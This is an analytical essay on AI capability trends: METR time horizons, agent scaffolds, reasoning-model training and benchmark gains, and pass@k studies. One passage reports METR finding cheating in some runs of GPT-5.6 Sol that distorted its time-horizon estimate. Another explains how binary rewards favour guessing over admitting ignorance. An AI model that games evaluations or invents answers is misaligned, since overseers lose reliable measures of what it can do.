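On a test of single steps, a rise from 95% to 99% is small and close enough to the ceiling that it could be mistaken for noise. On 20-step tasks, the same improvement raises the success rate by 46 points. If many kinds of work depend on that step, such as reading an error message correctly, they all seem to improve suddenly and at once. This weakens one kind of evidence for joint release, because long tasks in several fields can improve together even if only one underlying ability has changed.

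The formula fits the GAIA scores of GPT-4 with plugins fairly well. If a Level 1 question takes four steps on average, a score of 30.3% implies a reliability of 74% per step. Over 7.5 steps, the middle of the range for Level 2, that gives 11%, close to the actual 9.7%. Over 15 steps it gives 1%, or less than one of the 75 Level 3 questions. But four steps is a guess, and with three or five the Level 2 prediction would be 5% or 17%.

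### Where the independence assumption fails

If an agent notices and fixes a share r of its mistakes, its error rate per step falls from 1 − s to (1 − s)(1 − r). An agent that gets 95% of steps right and fixes four in five of its mistakes does as well as one that gets 99% right and fixes none. Some early agents could already do this a little. One GAIA question asks for the colour of the object that hides James Bond at the end of *Goldfinger*. When a search for the "object" didn't give the answer, GPT-4 searched for the parachute and got it right. Errors can also make further errors more likely, as when an agent misreads a file and bases the rest of its plan on the mistake.

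The formula also assumes that every task of a given length is equally hard. METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, around its time horizon as METR then measured it. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of them and always failed on another third. METR normally runs each task six times. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a model would succeed in all six on only about 1 task in 64. Many failures must therefore come from particular obstacles that the model can't get past by trying again.

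Claude Opus 4.5's results also depart from the formula. Its horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes at a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. With independent steps, the 80% horizon would have been about 93 minutes. METR fits a curve of the form

ln(p/(1 − p)) = b · ln(h/t)

where p is the chance of success, t is the time a person takes, h is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The two horizons imply that b is about 0.58, so doubling the length of a task from 4 hours 49 minutes lowers success from 50% to about 40%. Independent steps would lower it to 25%. The gentler decline probably reflects both recovery from errors and the mixture of tasks that the model can and can't do. It also means that Opus 4.5 was unreliable on many tasks far shorter than its headline figure.

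### What scaffolds added and what models added

SWE-agent, a scaffold that Princeton researchers released in 2024, let a model search through a project, view and edit files, and run the code. To show how much a scaffold can add, the table compares SWE-agent with the original method, in which the model writes a fix in one go.

| Model | SWE-bench, fix written in one go | SWE-bench, with SWE-agent |
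|---|---|---|
| Claude 2 | 1.96% | Not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1.31% | 12.47% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 3.79% | 10.46% |

The SWE-agent scaffold improved scores on this benchmark more than a new model generation did. It raised the log-odds of success by 2.4 for GPT-4 Turbo and 1.1 for Claude 3 Opus, while moving from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Opus without an agent raised them by 0.7.

Most of the gain came from letting the model work in a loop, where it could run a command, see the result and choose its next step. On a subset of 300 problems, GPT-4 Turbo solved 2.7% in one go, 11% with an ordinary command line and 18% with SWE-agent's special commands. Removing a check that rejected edits with syntax errors lowered the last figure to 15%. The check caught some mistakes before they could ruin later steps, though it didn't make the model better at writing code.

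METR's 2024 comparison of GPT-4 versions, which Aschenbrenner cites, found a larger role for the model. Unless the later scaffolds lowered performance, post-training accounts for at least 1.6 of the 2.5 gain in log-odds on METR's agent tasks. The studies are compatible, because a scaffold does little for a base model that doesn't reliably treat its input as a task.

GAIA scores rose with both better agent scaffolds and better models. *MMAC-Copilot* (2024) lists 4% for GPT-4 alone and 24% for FRIDAY, a later agent that also ran on GPT-4. By 2025, better models had raised scores further. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), GPT-4.1 scored 50.3% in one scaffold and 49.7% in another, so the choice between those two made little difference for that model. Claude Opus 4 scored 64.8% in the second scaffold. The two sets of results use different GAIA questions, so the later gains are only approximate.

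### The time-horizon series

METR's time horizons are the best record of how the lag on long tasks has changed. METR pays skilled professionals to complete most of its tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits the curve described above.

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 hour |
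| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours 34 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | Added to METR's chart in May 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first four figures come from METR's January 2026 update and predate a statistical correction in March that lowered recent values by up to 20%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Using a larger set of tasks, METR later estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023.

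Better models probably account for most of this growth. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes that METR ran most models in the series in the same scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview. More recently, METR has chosen a scaffold for each model after some trial runs, so the newest figures may include some gains from scaffolds. The original paper attributes the growth mainly to models becoming more reliable and better at adapting to mistakes, helped by better reasoning and tool use. These are the changes one would expect from the compounding formula.

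METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) examined areas beyond software, including self-driving and using a computer's graphical interface. It found similar exponential trends in time horizons, though the horizons themselves differed greatly between areas. Long tasks in many fields have therefore become more feasible over the same years.

### Limits of the measurement

METR's tasks have become too short for the best models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the plausible range for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. Longer tasks are expensive to create. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that having two people attempt each of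 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours and could easily cost over a million dollars.

The figures also depend on which tasks METR uses. GPT-5's horizon rose from 2 hours 17 minutes on the original set to 3 hours 34 minutes on the larger one, while the horizons of two GPT-4 versions fell by 35% and 57%. The human completion times are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon.

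The same proportional increase in time horizon can reflect different gains in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was near the bottom of the 2-to-30-minute range, where a small improvement in ability could produce a large apparent jump.

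Cheating is a newer problem. In June 2026, METR calculated three time horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The horizon was about 11 hours if runs with cheating counted as failures, 71 hours if METR left them out and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR didn't consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Most importantly, METR's original tasks are cleaner than ordinary work because they are self-contained and a program can usually check the result. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their performance drops substantially when judges assess the whole result rather than just whether it passes an automatic test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* provides some evidence from real work. Between March and October 2026, the estimated success rate of OpenAI's agents on its own research tasks rose from 23% to 46% for two- to four-hour tasks, and from 13% to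 35% for four- to eight-hour tasks. In log-odds, success on the longer tasks improved slightly more (1.3 compared with 1.0). Success also varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

Naam argues from data like these in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that METR's chart greatly overstates how long a task AI can complete in real research. The figures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI estimated both the length of its tasks and whether the agents succeeded. Still, OpenAI's agents failed at more than half of its two-to-four-hour tasks months after METR had measured a horizon of at least 16 hours for another company's model. That gap is large enough to make METR's time horizons a poor guide to everyday work, even if the trend is real.

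METR's update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A program can't easily check such work, so these results support the task-fit reading.

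Agents also use large budgets less effectively than people do. In July 2026, METR compared what agents and people spend to speed up the training of a small language model, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*. People spent roughly $2,500 for each 1% improvement, though METR considers that estimate very uncertain. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000 per run. The best two, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, achieved improvements of about 1% and 1.5%, while the apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. METR estimated that the best agent was better value than people only on budgets below about $3,300.

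## Reasoning models: where scores rose and where they did not

OpenAI announced o1, the first widely known reasoning model, in September 2024. It solved about three quarters of the problems on a hard maths exam where GPT-4o had solved about a tenth, but it did only slightly better than GPT-4o on a broad test of academic knowledge. Later comparisons of reasoning models showed a similar pattern. Scores on most benchmarks rose at least a little, which partly supports joint release. The largest gains came on problems that take many steps and have answers a program can check, as the task-fit reading predicts.

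### How OpenAI trained o1

OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), outlines o1's training but doesn't describe the training problems or the rewards. OpenAI used large-scale reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought. During training, o1 learned to notice and correct its mistakes, split difficult steps into simpler ones and try another approach when the current one wasn't working.

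*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) gives a much fuller account of DeepSeek's method. The company used verifiable rewards for maths and code, and a second reward for keeping the reasoning separate from the final answer. Neither reward depended on length, but responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands during training, presumably because longer reasoning more often led to a right answer. OpenAI may have used a different method.

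### Longer thinking at answer time

Comparing o1 with GPT-4o measures two changes at once, the reasoning training and the extra compute o1 uses to answer. OpenAI found that o1's score on the AIME, a US exam for top high-school maths students, rose steadily with both. The company ran most of its tests at the highest thinking setting, so users at lower settings would probably have seen smaller gains.

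Giving GPT-4o more attempts did not bring it close to o1 on AIME. OpenAI gave each model 64 attempts at every problem and took the most common answer. This raised GPT-4o's score only from 9.3% to 13.4%, while o1 scored 74.4% with a single attempt. Voting is only one way to use extra compute, though, and it fails whenever a wrong answer is the most common one.

More attempts still helped o1 a lot. Its AIME score rose from 74% to 83% with a vote among 64 answers, and to 93% when a learned scoring function picked from 1,000. OpenAI also trained a version of o1 further for programming contests and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. It scored 213 points under the contest's limit of 50 submissions per problem, around the middle of the human contestants. With 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal.

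Epoch AI tried to separate the effects of training and longer thinking by comparing Claude 3.5 Sonnet with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first with extended thinking off and then with it on. Changing the model and turning on extended thinking contributed about equally to the compute-equivalent gain. If the total gain is tenfold, each would account for a factor of about 3.2. This estimate assumes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet is just Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training, which Anthropic hasn't confirmed. Even with extended thinking off, the newer model wrote two to three times as much as the older one, so some of the gain Epoch AI attributes to training may come from longer answers.

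### Uneven gains in OpenAI's own tests

These are the scores that OpenAI published for single attempts, with the gains in log-odds added:

| Test | GPT-4o | o1 | Gain in points | Gain in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 9.3% | 74.4% | 65.1 | 3.3 |
| MATH (competition maths) | 60.3% | 94.8% | 34.5 | 2.5 |
| GPQA Diamond, physics | 59.5% | 92.8% | 33.3 | 2.2 |
| GPQA Diamond, chemistry | 40.2% | 64.7% | 24.5 | 1.0 |
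| GPQA Diamond, biology | 61.6% | 69.2% | 7.6 | 0.3 |
| MathVista (maths problems with images) | 63.8% | 73.9% | 10.1 | 0.5 |
| MMMU (academic questions with images) | 69.1% | 78.2% | 9.1 | 0.5 |
| MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects) | 88.0% | 90.8% | 2.8 | 0.3 |

On the AIME, the gain in log-odds was about eleven times as large as on MMLU. The gains on programming contests were also among the largest. On Codeforces, a contest website, GPT-4o's rating put it above 11% of human competitors, and o1's above 89%.

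GPQA's three subjects share a format and a level of difficulty, but the gains still differed widely between them. OpenAI doesn't explain why. One plausible reason is that physics questions more often need a chain of calculations, while biology questions depend more on knowing the relevant facts. That would match Sprague and colleagues' finding that chain-of-thought prompting helped mainly with questions that involved an equals sign.

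The biology result is weak evidence, though, because it rests on so few questions. When OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, GPT-4o, o1-preview and o1 scored 63.2%, 73.7% and 68.4% in biology, which correspond to 12, 14 and 13 right answers out of 19. Each question is worth more than 5 points, so the true gain could be zero or several times larger than the measured gain. The same arithmetic gives 86 questions for physics and 93 for chemistry, so the gap between those two subjects is more likely to be real.

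MMLU scores are doubtful for a different reason, since GPT-4o was already close to the ceiling. DeepSeek tested its models on MMLU and two related tests, which allows a rough check. From DeepSeek-V3 to DeepSeek-R1, the log-odds of a correct answer rose by 0.25 on MMLU, 0.47 on MMLU-Redux, which has a corrected answer key, and 0.51 on MMLU-Pro, which is harder. The ceiling and the errors in MMLU's answer key therefore probably hide about half of the improvement. But the gain on the AIME was 1.8, so academic knowledge still improved far less than maths.

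The small gain on MathVista suggests that better mathematical reasoning doesn't fully carry over to problems that include a picture. A model that misreads a graph will get the wrong answer however well it reasons afterwards.

Maths scores rose between o1-preview, which OpenAI released first, and o1, but general knowledge scores did not. The AIME score rose from 44.6% to 74.4%, while the MMLU score fell from 92.3% to 90.8%. OpenAI doesn't say what changed between the two versions. If o1 differs mainly in having more reasoning training or thinking time, then the increase improved maths without improving general knowledge.

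### What people preferred

OpenAI also asked human trainers to compare answers from o1-preview and GPT-4o to difficult open-ended requests, without telling them which model wrote each answer. The trainers preferred o1-preview by a large margin for data analysis, coding and maths, but they didn't prefer it for some tasks that mostly involve language. OpenAI concluded that o1-preview was "not well-suited for all use cases". According to Epoch AI, personal writing and text editing were among the areas with minimal improvement.

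This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on questions with short, checkable answers. It is limited because the trainers worked for OpenAI and saw only requests that OpenAI considered challenging. The result also covers only o1-preview, and it can't show whether reasoning training is bad for writing or OpenAI had put less work into this model's writing.

### Epoch AI's matched pairs

In 2025, Epoch AI looked for the same pattern across many models. For every benchmark in its database with scores for both models in a reasoning and non-reasoning pair, it compared the average score of the reasoning models with that of their non-reasoning partners. About 10% of the benchmarks showed essentially no improvement. On most of the others, the reasoning models scored more than 5 percentage points higher.

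Epoch AI counted in percentage points, so its result shows that gains were common but not that they were similar in size. Its estimates of compute-equivalent gain suggest that the sizes differed. From GPT-4o to o1, the gain was about ninefold on GPQA Diamond and around tenfold on maths tests. But for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its largest thinking budget, the gain was four times as large on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of practice problems for the AIME, as on GPQA Diamond. Within maths, OpenAI's models gained more on the mock AIME than on MATH, while Claude gained more on MATH.

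Two benchmarks barely improved. One, by Lech Mazur, scores creative fiction for how coherent and engaging it is. In the other, GeoBench, models estimate the latitude and longitude where a photograph was taken. Epoch AI suggests that fiction is hard to score automatically, so it gives developers a poor training signal. On GeoBench, models may be limited by how well they interpret images, and companies have probably put less effort into locating photographs than into maths.

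Both explanations have exceptions. Reasoning models did notably better on VPCT, another test that uses images. On AidanBench, which tests for creative open-ended answers, o1 and two versions of o3-mini beat GPT-4.5, a non-reasoning model that has a reputation for good writing and was probably trained with much more compute. Epoch AI still thinks that easy checking and reliance on images are roughly the right factors, but it doubts that anyone can predict the gain on a particular benchmark.

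Epoch AI warns of a bias towards easily checked tasks, so the finding that 90% of benchmarks improved may overstate how widely reasoning helps. In a database with the same number of tests, but of negotiation, teaching or fiction, a much larger share might have shown no gain.

### A test for acceleration

If reasoning training improved models broadly, progress on many measures should have sped up after o1. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this on four:

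- the Epoch Capabilities Index
- the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon
- an index of several maths tests, including FrontierMath and OTIS Mock AIME
- an index based on WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems

To put different maths tests on one scale, Epoch AI estimated the skill of each model and the difficulty of each question together. It used the standard testing formula for the chance of a right answer, given skill s and difficulty d, with an extra factor a for how sharply a question separates stronger models from weaker ones:

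1/(1 + e^(−a(s−d)))

A model that solves a few very hard problems can then rank above one that solves many easy ones.

Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure. The simplest was a straight line, meaning constant progress. Others bent upwards at various rates, and one consisted of two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The researchers judged the curves by how well they predicted the future:

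1. Fit each curve to the data up to a cutoff, such as June 2024 for the Capabilities Index.
2. Use it to predict the scores of later models, and record the errors over the next six months.
3. Move the cutoff forward by one observation and repeat.
4. Average the errors and compare the curves.

This procedure guards against curves that fit the past well only because they are flexible. Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, for example by using only the main releases from three companies, and its broad conclusions stayed the same.

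Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. The pair of lines predicted all three best. It showed a one-off jump for reasoning models, followed by progress two to three times as fast as for other models. Several of the bending curves predicted the measures nearly as well, so it's unclear from the data whether progress jumped or accelerated gradually. The cause is also uncertain, because within the same few months companies started using more reinforcement learning, using more compute to produce answers, and training models to write out their reasoning.

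WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. A simple version of task fit does not easily explain this, because a program can score WeirdML's tasks. Epoch AI suggests that the test conditions matter, since a model gets only five attempts to submit working code and has no outside tools, and recent training has not focused on that kind of setting. If so, being easy to check would be necessary for a large gain but not sufficient, because developers would also have to train on something similar. The null result is tentative because the benchmark had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a change of pace hard to detect.

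The three positive results may also partly reflect the same improvement, because all three measures lean towards maths and programming. A measure of writing or office work over the same years would better test whether the gains were broad, but few such benchmarks cover enough old and new models.

### DeepSeek-R1 stage by stage

DeepSeek tested R1 at each stage of its training, which gives a rare view of what reasoning training did apart from everything else in a commercial release. It started from the base model of DeepSeek-V3 and proceeded in four stages:

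1. It fine-tuned the base model on thousands of examples of long reasoning.
2. It ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems.
3. It fine-tuned the base model again, on a mixture of reasoning examples from the previous stage and other examples, such as writing and factual questions.
4. It ran a final round of reinforcement learning on both reasoning and general requests.

| Test | DeepSeek-V3 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 (R1) |
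|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (maths) | 39.2% | 59.0% | 74.0% | 78.1% | 79.8% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming contests) | 36.2% | 57.5% | 63.5% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| SWE-bench Verified (real software problems) | 42.0% | 39.6% | 44.6% | 45.6% | 49.2% |
| Aider-Polyglot (editing code) | 49.6% | 6.7% | 25.6% | 44.8% | 53.3% |
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 24.9% | 17.8% | 28.2% | 24.9% | 30.1% |
| IF-Eval (following format instructions) | 86.1% | 71.7% | 72.0% | 78.1% | 83.3% |
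| AlpacaEval 2.0 (general requests, judged by a language model) | 70.0% | 50.1% | 55.8% | 62.1% | 87.6% |

Maths and general helpfulness both improved from V3 to R1, but at different stages of training and for different reasons. Reinforcement learning on reasoning, in stage 2, added 0.7 to the log-odds on the AIME and nothing on IF-Eval. The last stage added 1.5 to the log-odds on AlpacaEval and only 0.1 on the AIME. This fits what Epoch AI calls the contingent explanation, in which abilities improve together because a developer works on each of them.

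Stage 2 had some effect outside reasoning. The SimpleQA score rose by 10 points, but part of that rise may be a recovery, because stage 1 had lowered it. The low Aider-Polyglot score after stage 1 probably has little to do with coding ability. The test requires edits in a particular format, and a model that gets the format wrong fails even if its code is right.

DeepSeek's list of R1's weaknesses changed between versions of its paper. The Vector Institute's *deepseek r1*, a summary of the original version, reports that R1 was worse than V3 at calling functions, producing structured output such as JSON, role-playing and conversations with several turns. The current version of *DeepSeek-R1* still describes R1's structured output as weaker than that of existing models and adds that R1 can't use tools such as search engines. R1 sometimes answered in English when the question was in another language.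 Worked examples in the prompt consistently made it worse, although they had helped GPT-3. V3 also scored nearly 3 points higher than R1 on IF-Eval, even though the paper praises R1's results there.

Software engineering barely improved. DeepSeek says it did little reinforcement learning on such tasks because checking a change to a large project takes a long time. It expected structured output and tool use to be easy to fix, since suitable training environments aren't hard to build. These lags therefore reflect what DeepSeek had trained R1 to do by January 2025 more than any limit on reasoning models.

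Writing is a harder case because no rule can reliably score it. When DeepSeek used a learned reward model for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell, so DeepSeek kept that part of the training short. R1's high score on AlpacaEval similarly deserves some suspicion because a language model judges the answers. But people also liked R1's answers. Chatbot Arena ranks models by users' votes between two anonymous answers, and a week after its release, R1 shared first place there in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting.

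### Factual recall and invented facts

More reasoning can't supply a fact that the model never learned. SimpleQA tests factual knowledge with 4,326 short questions, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. GPT-4o answered 38.2% correctly and o1-preview 42.7%, according to figures collected in *Open Deep Search* (2025). DeepSeek lists 47.0% for a later version of o1. The gain from GPT-4o to that version is 0.4 in log-odds, about a ninth of the gain on the AIME.

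The gap between math and factual recall is even clearer in small reasoning models. In DeepSeek's comparison, o1-mini solved 63.6% of AIME problems to GPT-4o's 9.3%, but it answered only 7.0% of SimpleQA questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for GPT-4o. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that gpt-oss-120b answered 16.8% of SimpleQA questions correctly and 78.2% incorrectly, while gpt-oss-20b answered 6.7% correctly and 91.4% incorrectly. OpenAI attributes these results to the models' size, because smaller models know less about the world and tend to make up more.

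In o3's April 2025 system card, OpenAI compared the model with o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people. Correct answers rose from 47% to 59%, but invented answers also rose, from 16% to 33%. Model size doesn't explain the increase in invented answers. OpenAI observed that o3 makes more claims overall, so it makes more true ones and more false ones, and said that more research was needed to understand why.

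If every question counts as right, wrong or unanswered, o1 attempted 63% of the questions and got 75% of those right, while o3 attempted 92% and got 64% of those right. As a share of all questions, o3's right answers rose by 12 points and its wrong answers by 17. The additional right answers came from somewhat more knowledge or from good guessing, but o3 was worse at declining when it should have.

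Reinforcement learning could have this effect. If a right answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0, a wrong guess earns the same as admitting ignorance, so training favours guessing. OpenAI hasn't said whether it trained o3 with rewards of this kind.

The PersonQA result also rests on a test that outsiders can't inspect. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, noted that OpenAI had apparently shared no further details about the test, and he wasn't sure the figures justified dozens of headlines about o3's errors. OpenAI's reported invention rate for o4-mini on PersonQA also changed, from 48% in its April card to 36% in the model card it published in August. On SimpleQA, whose questions are public, the invention rate rose much less from o1 to o3, from 44% to 51%.

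### Common and uncommon text

Traces of how models learn in pretraining also remained after reasoning training. Before o1, McCoy and colleagues had shown that language models do better when the right answer is likely text, even on tasks where likelihood should not matter. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of these tests on o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*

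One test was a shift cipher, which replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a shift of 13, "hello" becomes "uryyb". Decoding takes the same steps whether the message is an ordinary sentence or an odd string of words, but o1-preview decoded 92% of the messages with the most likely text and only 47% of those with the least likely. It showed the same tendency when translating from Pig Latin, reversing lists of words and swapping certain words with their neighbours.

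o1-preview did much better on unusual versions of familiar tasks. Earlier models could form an acronym from the first letter of each word but often failed when they had to use the second letter. o1-preview scored 100% on the first version and 99.9% on the second. This is some of the better evidence for joint release, because OpenAI is unlikely to have trained the model on acronyms made from second letters. A general ability to follow a procedure step by step would explain it.

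Scores this close to 100% could hide a remaining difference, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting in alphabetical order than in reverse. When the messages were unlikely, it decoded the common 13-letter shift more accurately than a 12-letter shift. It also wrote far more reasoning for the rare version of the acronym task, though it scored almost the same on both versions. Rare versions of tasks were still harder for o1-preview, but less so than for earlier models, and on easy problems the extra reasoning mostly made up for the difference.

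### Medicine

*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) found that reasoning versions of models usually beat the ordinary instruction-tuned versions on medical questions, which depend more on factual knowledge than maths does. It tested 61 models on up to 30 medical benchmarks and ranked them by how often each did better than the others.

The exception was Ministral, a family of small models from the French company Mistral. Its reasoning versions did worse than the ordinary ones on almost every dataset, sometimes by a lot. Warner and colleagues couldn't identify the cause. The reasoning training might have erased some knowledge or been too short, or the two versions might have had quite different training data. Adding reasoning to a model therefore doesn't guarantee an improvement outside maths and coding.

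OpenAI's gpt-oss models allow a more controlled comparison, because users can set their reasoning effort to low, medium or high without changing the weights. More effort improved results on every dataset except PubMedQA, which uses questions about research papers, and MedHALT-NOTA, which tests for invented answers. At high effort, the larger gpt-oss model came eleventh among the 71 configurations, even though it answered so few of SimpleQA's obscure factual questions correctly. Exam-style medical questions apparently depend on working through the options as well as on recall.

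Models generally wrote more on the questions they got wrong, probably because hard questions cause both long answers and errors. The gpt-oss results are evidence against long reasoning causing the errors, since the same models scored higher when they reasoned for longer.

Even good reasoning models scored low on the hardest questions. The average score on MedXpertQA, a set of expert-level medical questions, was about 24%, and large open models reached only about 29%. Success on checkable questions also didn't always carry over to open-ended ones. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first on the benchmarks with checkable answers but eighth of twelve on the open-ended ones, which other language models graded. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came fourth on the checkable benchmarks with extended thinking off, just ahead of GPT-5.2 at medium effort. By the time of these tests, a model could match strong reasoning models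 in medicine without a long chain of thought before each answer.

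## Whether reasoning training added ability, and whether it carried to other subjects

Reasoning training raised scores most in maths and code, but a higher score doesn't show whether a model gained an ability or became more reliable at using one it already had. To find out, researchers have given base models hundreds of attempts at each problem and compared them with the trained versions. They have also trained small open models on a single subject and measured how their performance changed in other subjects. In maths, much of the gain seems to have come from abilities the base model already had, though there are clear exceptions outside maths. Gains outside the trained subject depend heavily on the starting model.

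### What many attempts can show

If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem in 1% of attempts has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts, and a 99% chance in 500. A low single-attempt score therefore does not necessarily mean that the model lacks the ability. Pass@k is the chance of solving a problem at least once in k attempts, averaged over all the problems in a test. When k is large, it is often called coverage.

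Training can raise pass@1 while lowering coverage. Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model solves the first in 20% of attempts and the second in 1%. Its pass@1 is 10.5%, and in 1,000 attempts it will almost certainly solve each problem at least once. If training raises the success rate to 90% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, pass@1 rises to 45% but coverage falls to 50%.

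Coverage also counts lucky guesses. GPQA questions have four options, so random guessing would get 99% of them right at least once in 16 attempts. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and 1,024 random guesses would include the right one 64% of the time. Models don't guess evenly, but some of their rare successes probably come from bad reasoning that happens to end in the right number. Wen and colleagues found in 2026 that checking the reasoning as well as the answer can change which model has better coverage.

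### Does the base model catch up?

Yue and colleagues made a prominent case against added ability in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025). Their trained models did better than the base models when given a few attempts at each problem, but the base models caught up or moved ahead when given many. This result would be expected if training made existing abilities easier to access. In *ProRL* (2025), by contrast, Liu and colleagues found that much longer training widened the range of problems the models could solve, mainly on tasks where the base model had rarely succeeded.

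Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, found both patterns in one set of experiments. They trained two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-14B-Base and Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B-IT, on the same 48,000 maths problems, with a verifiable reward for the final answer. They sampled 1,024 responses to every question in six tests, including BoxNet, a planning task of moving coloured boxes to their targets.

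| Test | Qwen, pass@1 | Qwen, pass@1024 | Gemma, pass@1 | Gemma, pass@1024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 73.0% → 87.1% | 97.8% → 96.6% | 81.3% → 82.7% | 94.8% → 94.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% → 33.5% | 90.0% → 83.3% | 24.4% → 27.8% | 80.0% → 76.7% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% → 24.0% | 76.7% → 83.3% | 18.1% → 20.5% | 66.7% → 60.0% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% → 25.8% | 63.1% → 63.7% | 23.3% → 21.2% | 55.7% → 54.9% |
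| GPQA Diamond (science) | 36.7% → 46.0% | 100% → 97.5% | 39.0% → 38.6% | 97.0% → 97.5% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% → 9.9% | 34.0% → 51.0% | 9.1% → 7.3% | 16.0% → 30.0% |

Training raised pass@1 and lowered coverage in five of the six comparisons on maths tests. Outside maths, it did both only for Qwen on GPQA, where guessing makes coverage almost meaningless.

The losses of coverage in maths, at one to six questions each, are too small to prove much. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen lost two questions that its base version had rarely solved, one three times in 1,024 attempts and the other once. On AIME 2025 it gained two, one of them through a single correct answer. Cheng and colleagues' test found that either change could easily be due to chance. Even a model that fails 1,024 times in a row might have a success rate as high as 0.29%. The evidence that base models catch up with trained ones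 in maths is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they overtake them. Catching up can also take hundreds of attempts. On AIME 2024, the trained Qwen still led by 78.9% to 75.9% after 256.

BoxNet is much better evidence that training can add something. After training, Gemma still solved all 16 problems that its original version had solved, and it solved 14 more, which is very unlikely to be chance. On one of the new problems, it failed all 1,024 times before training and succeeded 749 times afterwards. In two answers that Cheng and colleagues compared, the original model's plan delivered only one of three boxes, while the trained model's plan delivered all three. Both plans were in the required format, so formatting doesn't explain the difference. By Li and Liu's standard, this counts as creating ability, at least for anyone who can't make many more than 1,000 attempts.

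The same Gemma model became less reliable on BoxNet overall after training. It gave 2,819 fewer right answers on the 16 problems it could already solve, and gained only 1,011 on the 14 it newly solved. A user with one attempt would have done better with the original model, while the trained one would have suited someone who could make 1,000 attempts and check the plans.

Training can also remove a method that the base model used often. Cheng and colleagues trained another version of Qwen on the maths problems plus 5,000 coding problems. It solved far more CodeContests problems on the first attempt (31.6%, up from 19.7%). But with 1,024 attempts at each problem, it solved 12 that the base model didn't and missed 22 that the base model solved. That split could be chance, but chance can't explain one of the losses, a task to add up the differences between all pairs of numbers in a list of up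 to 100,000. The base model succeeded in 375 of its 1,024 attempts, including one where it sorted the list first, which makes the sum quick to compute. Every program the trained version wrote ran out of time.

### Fewer strategies, some of them unfamiliar

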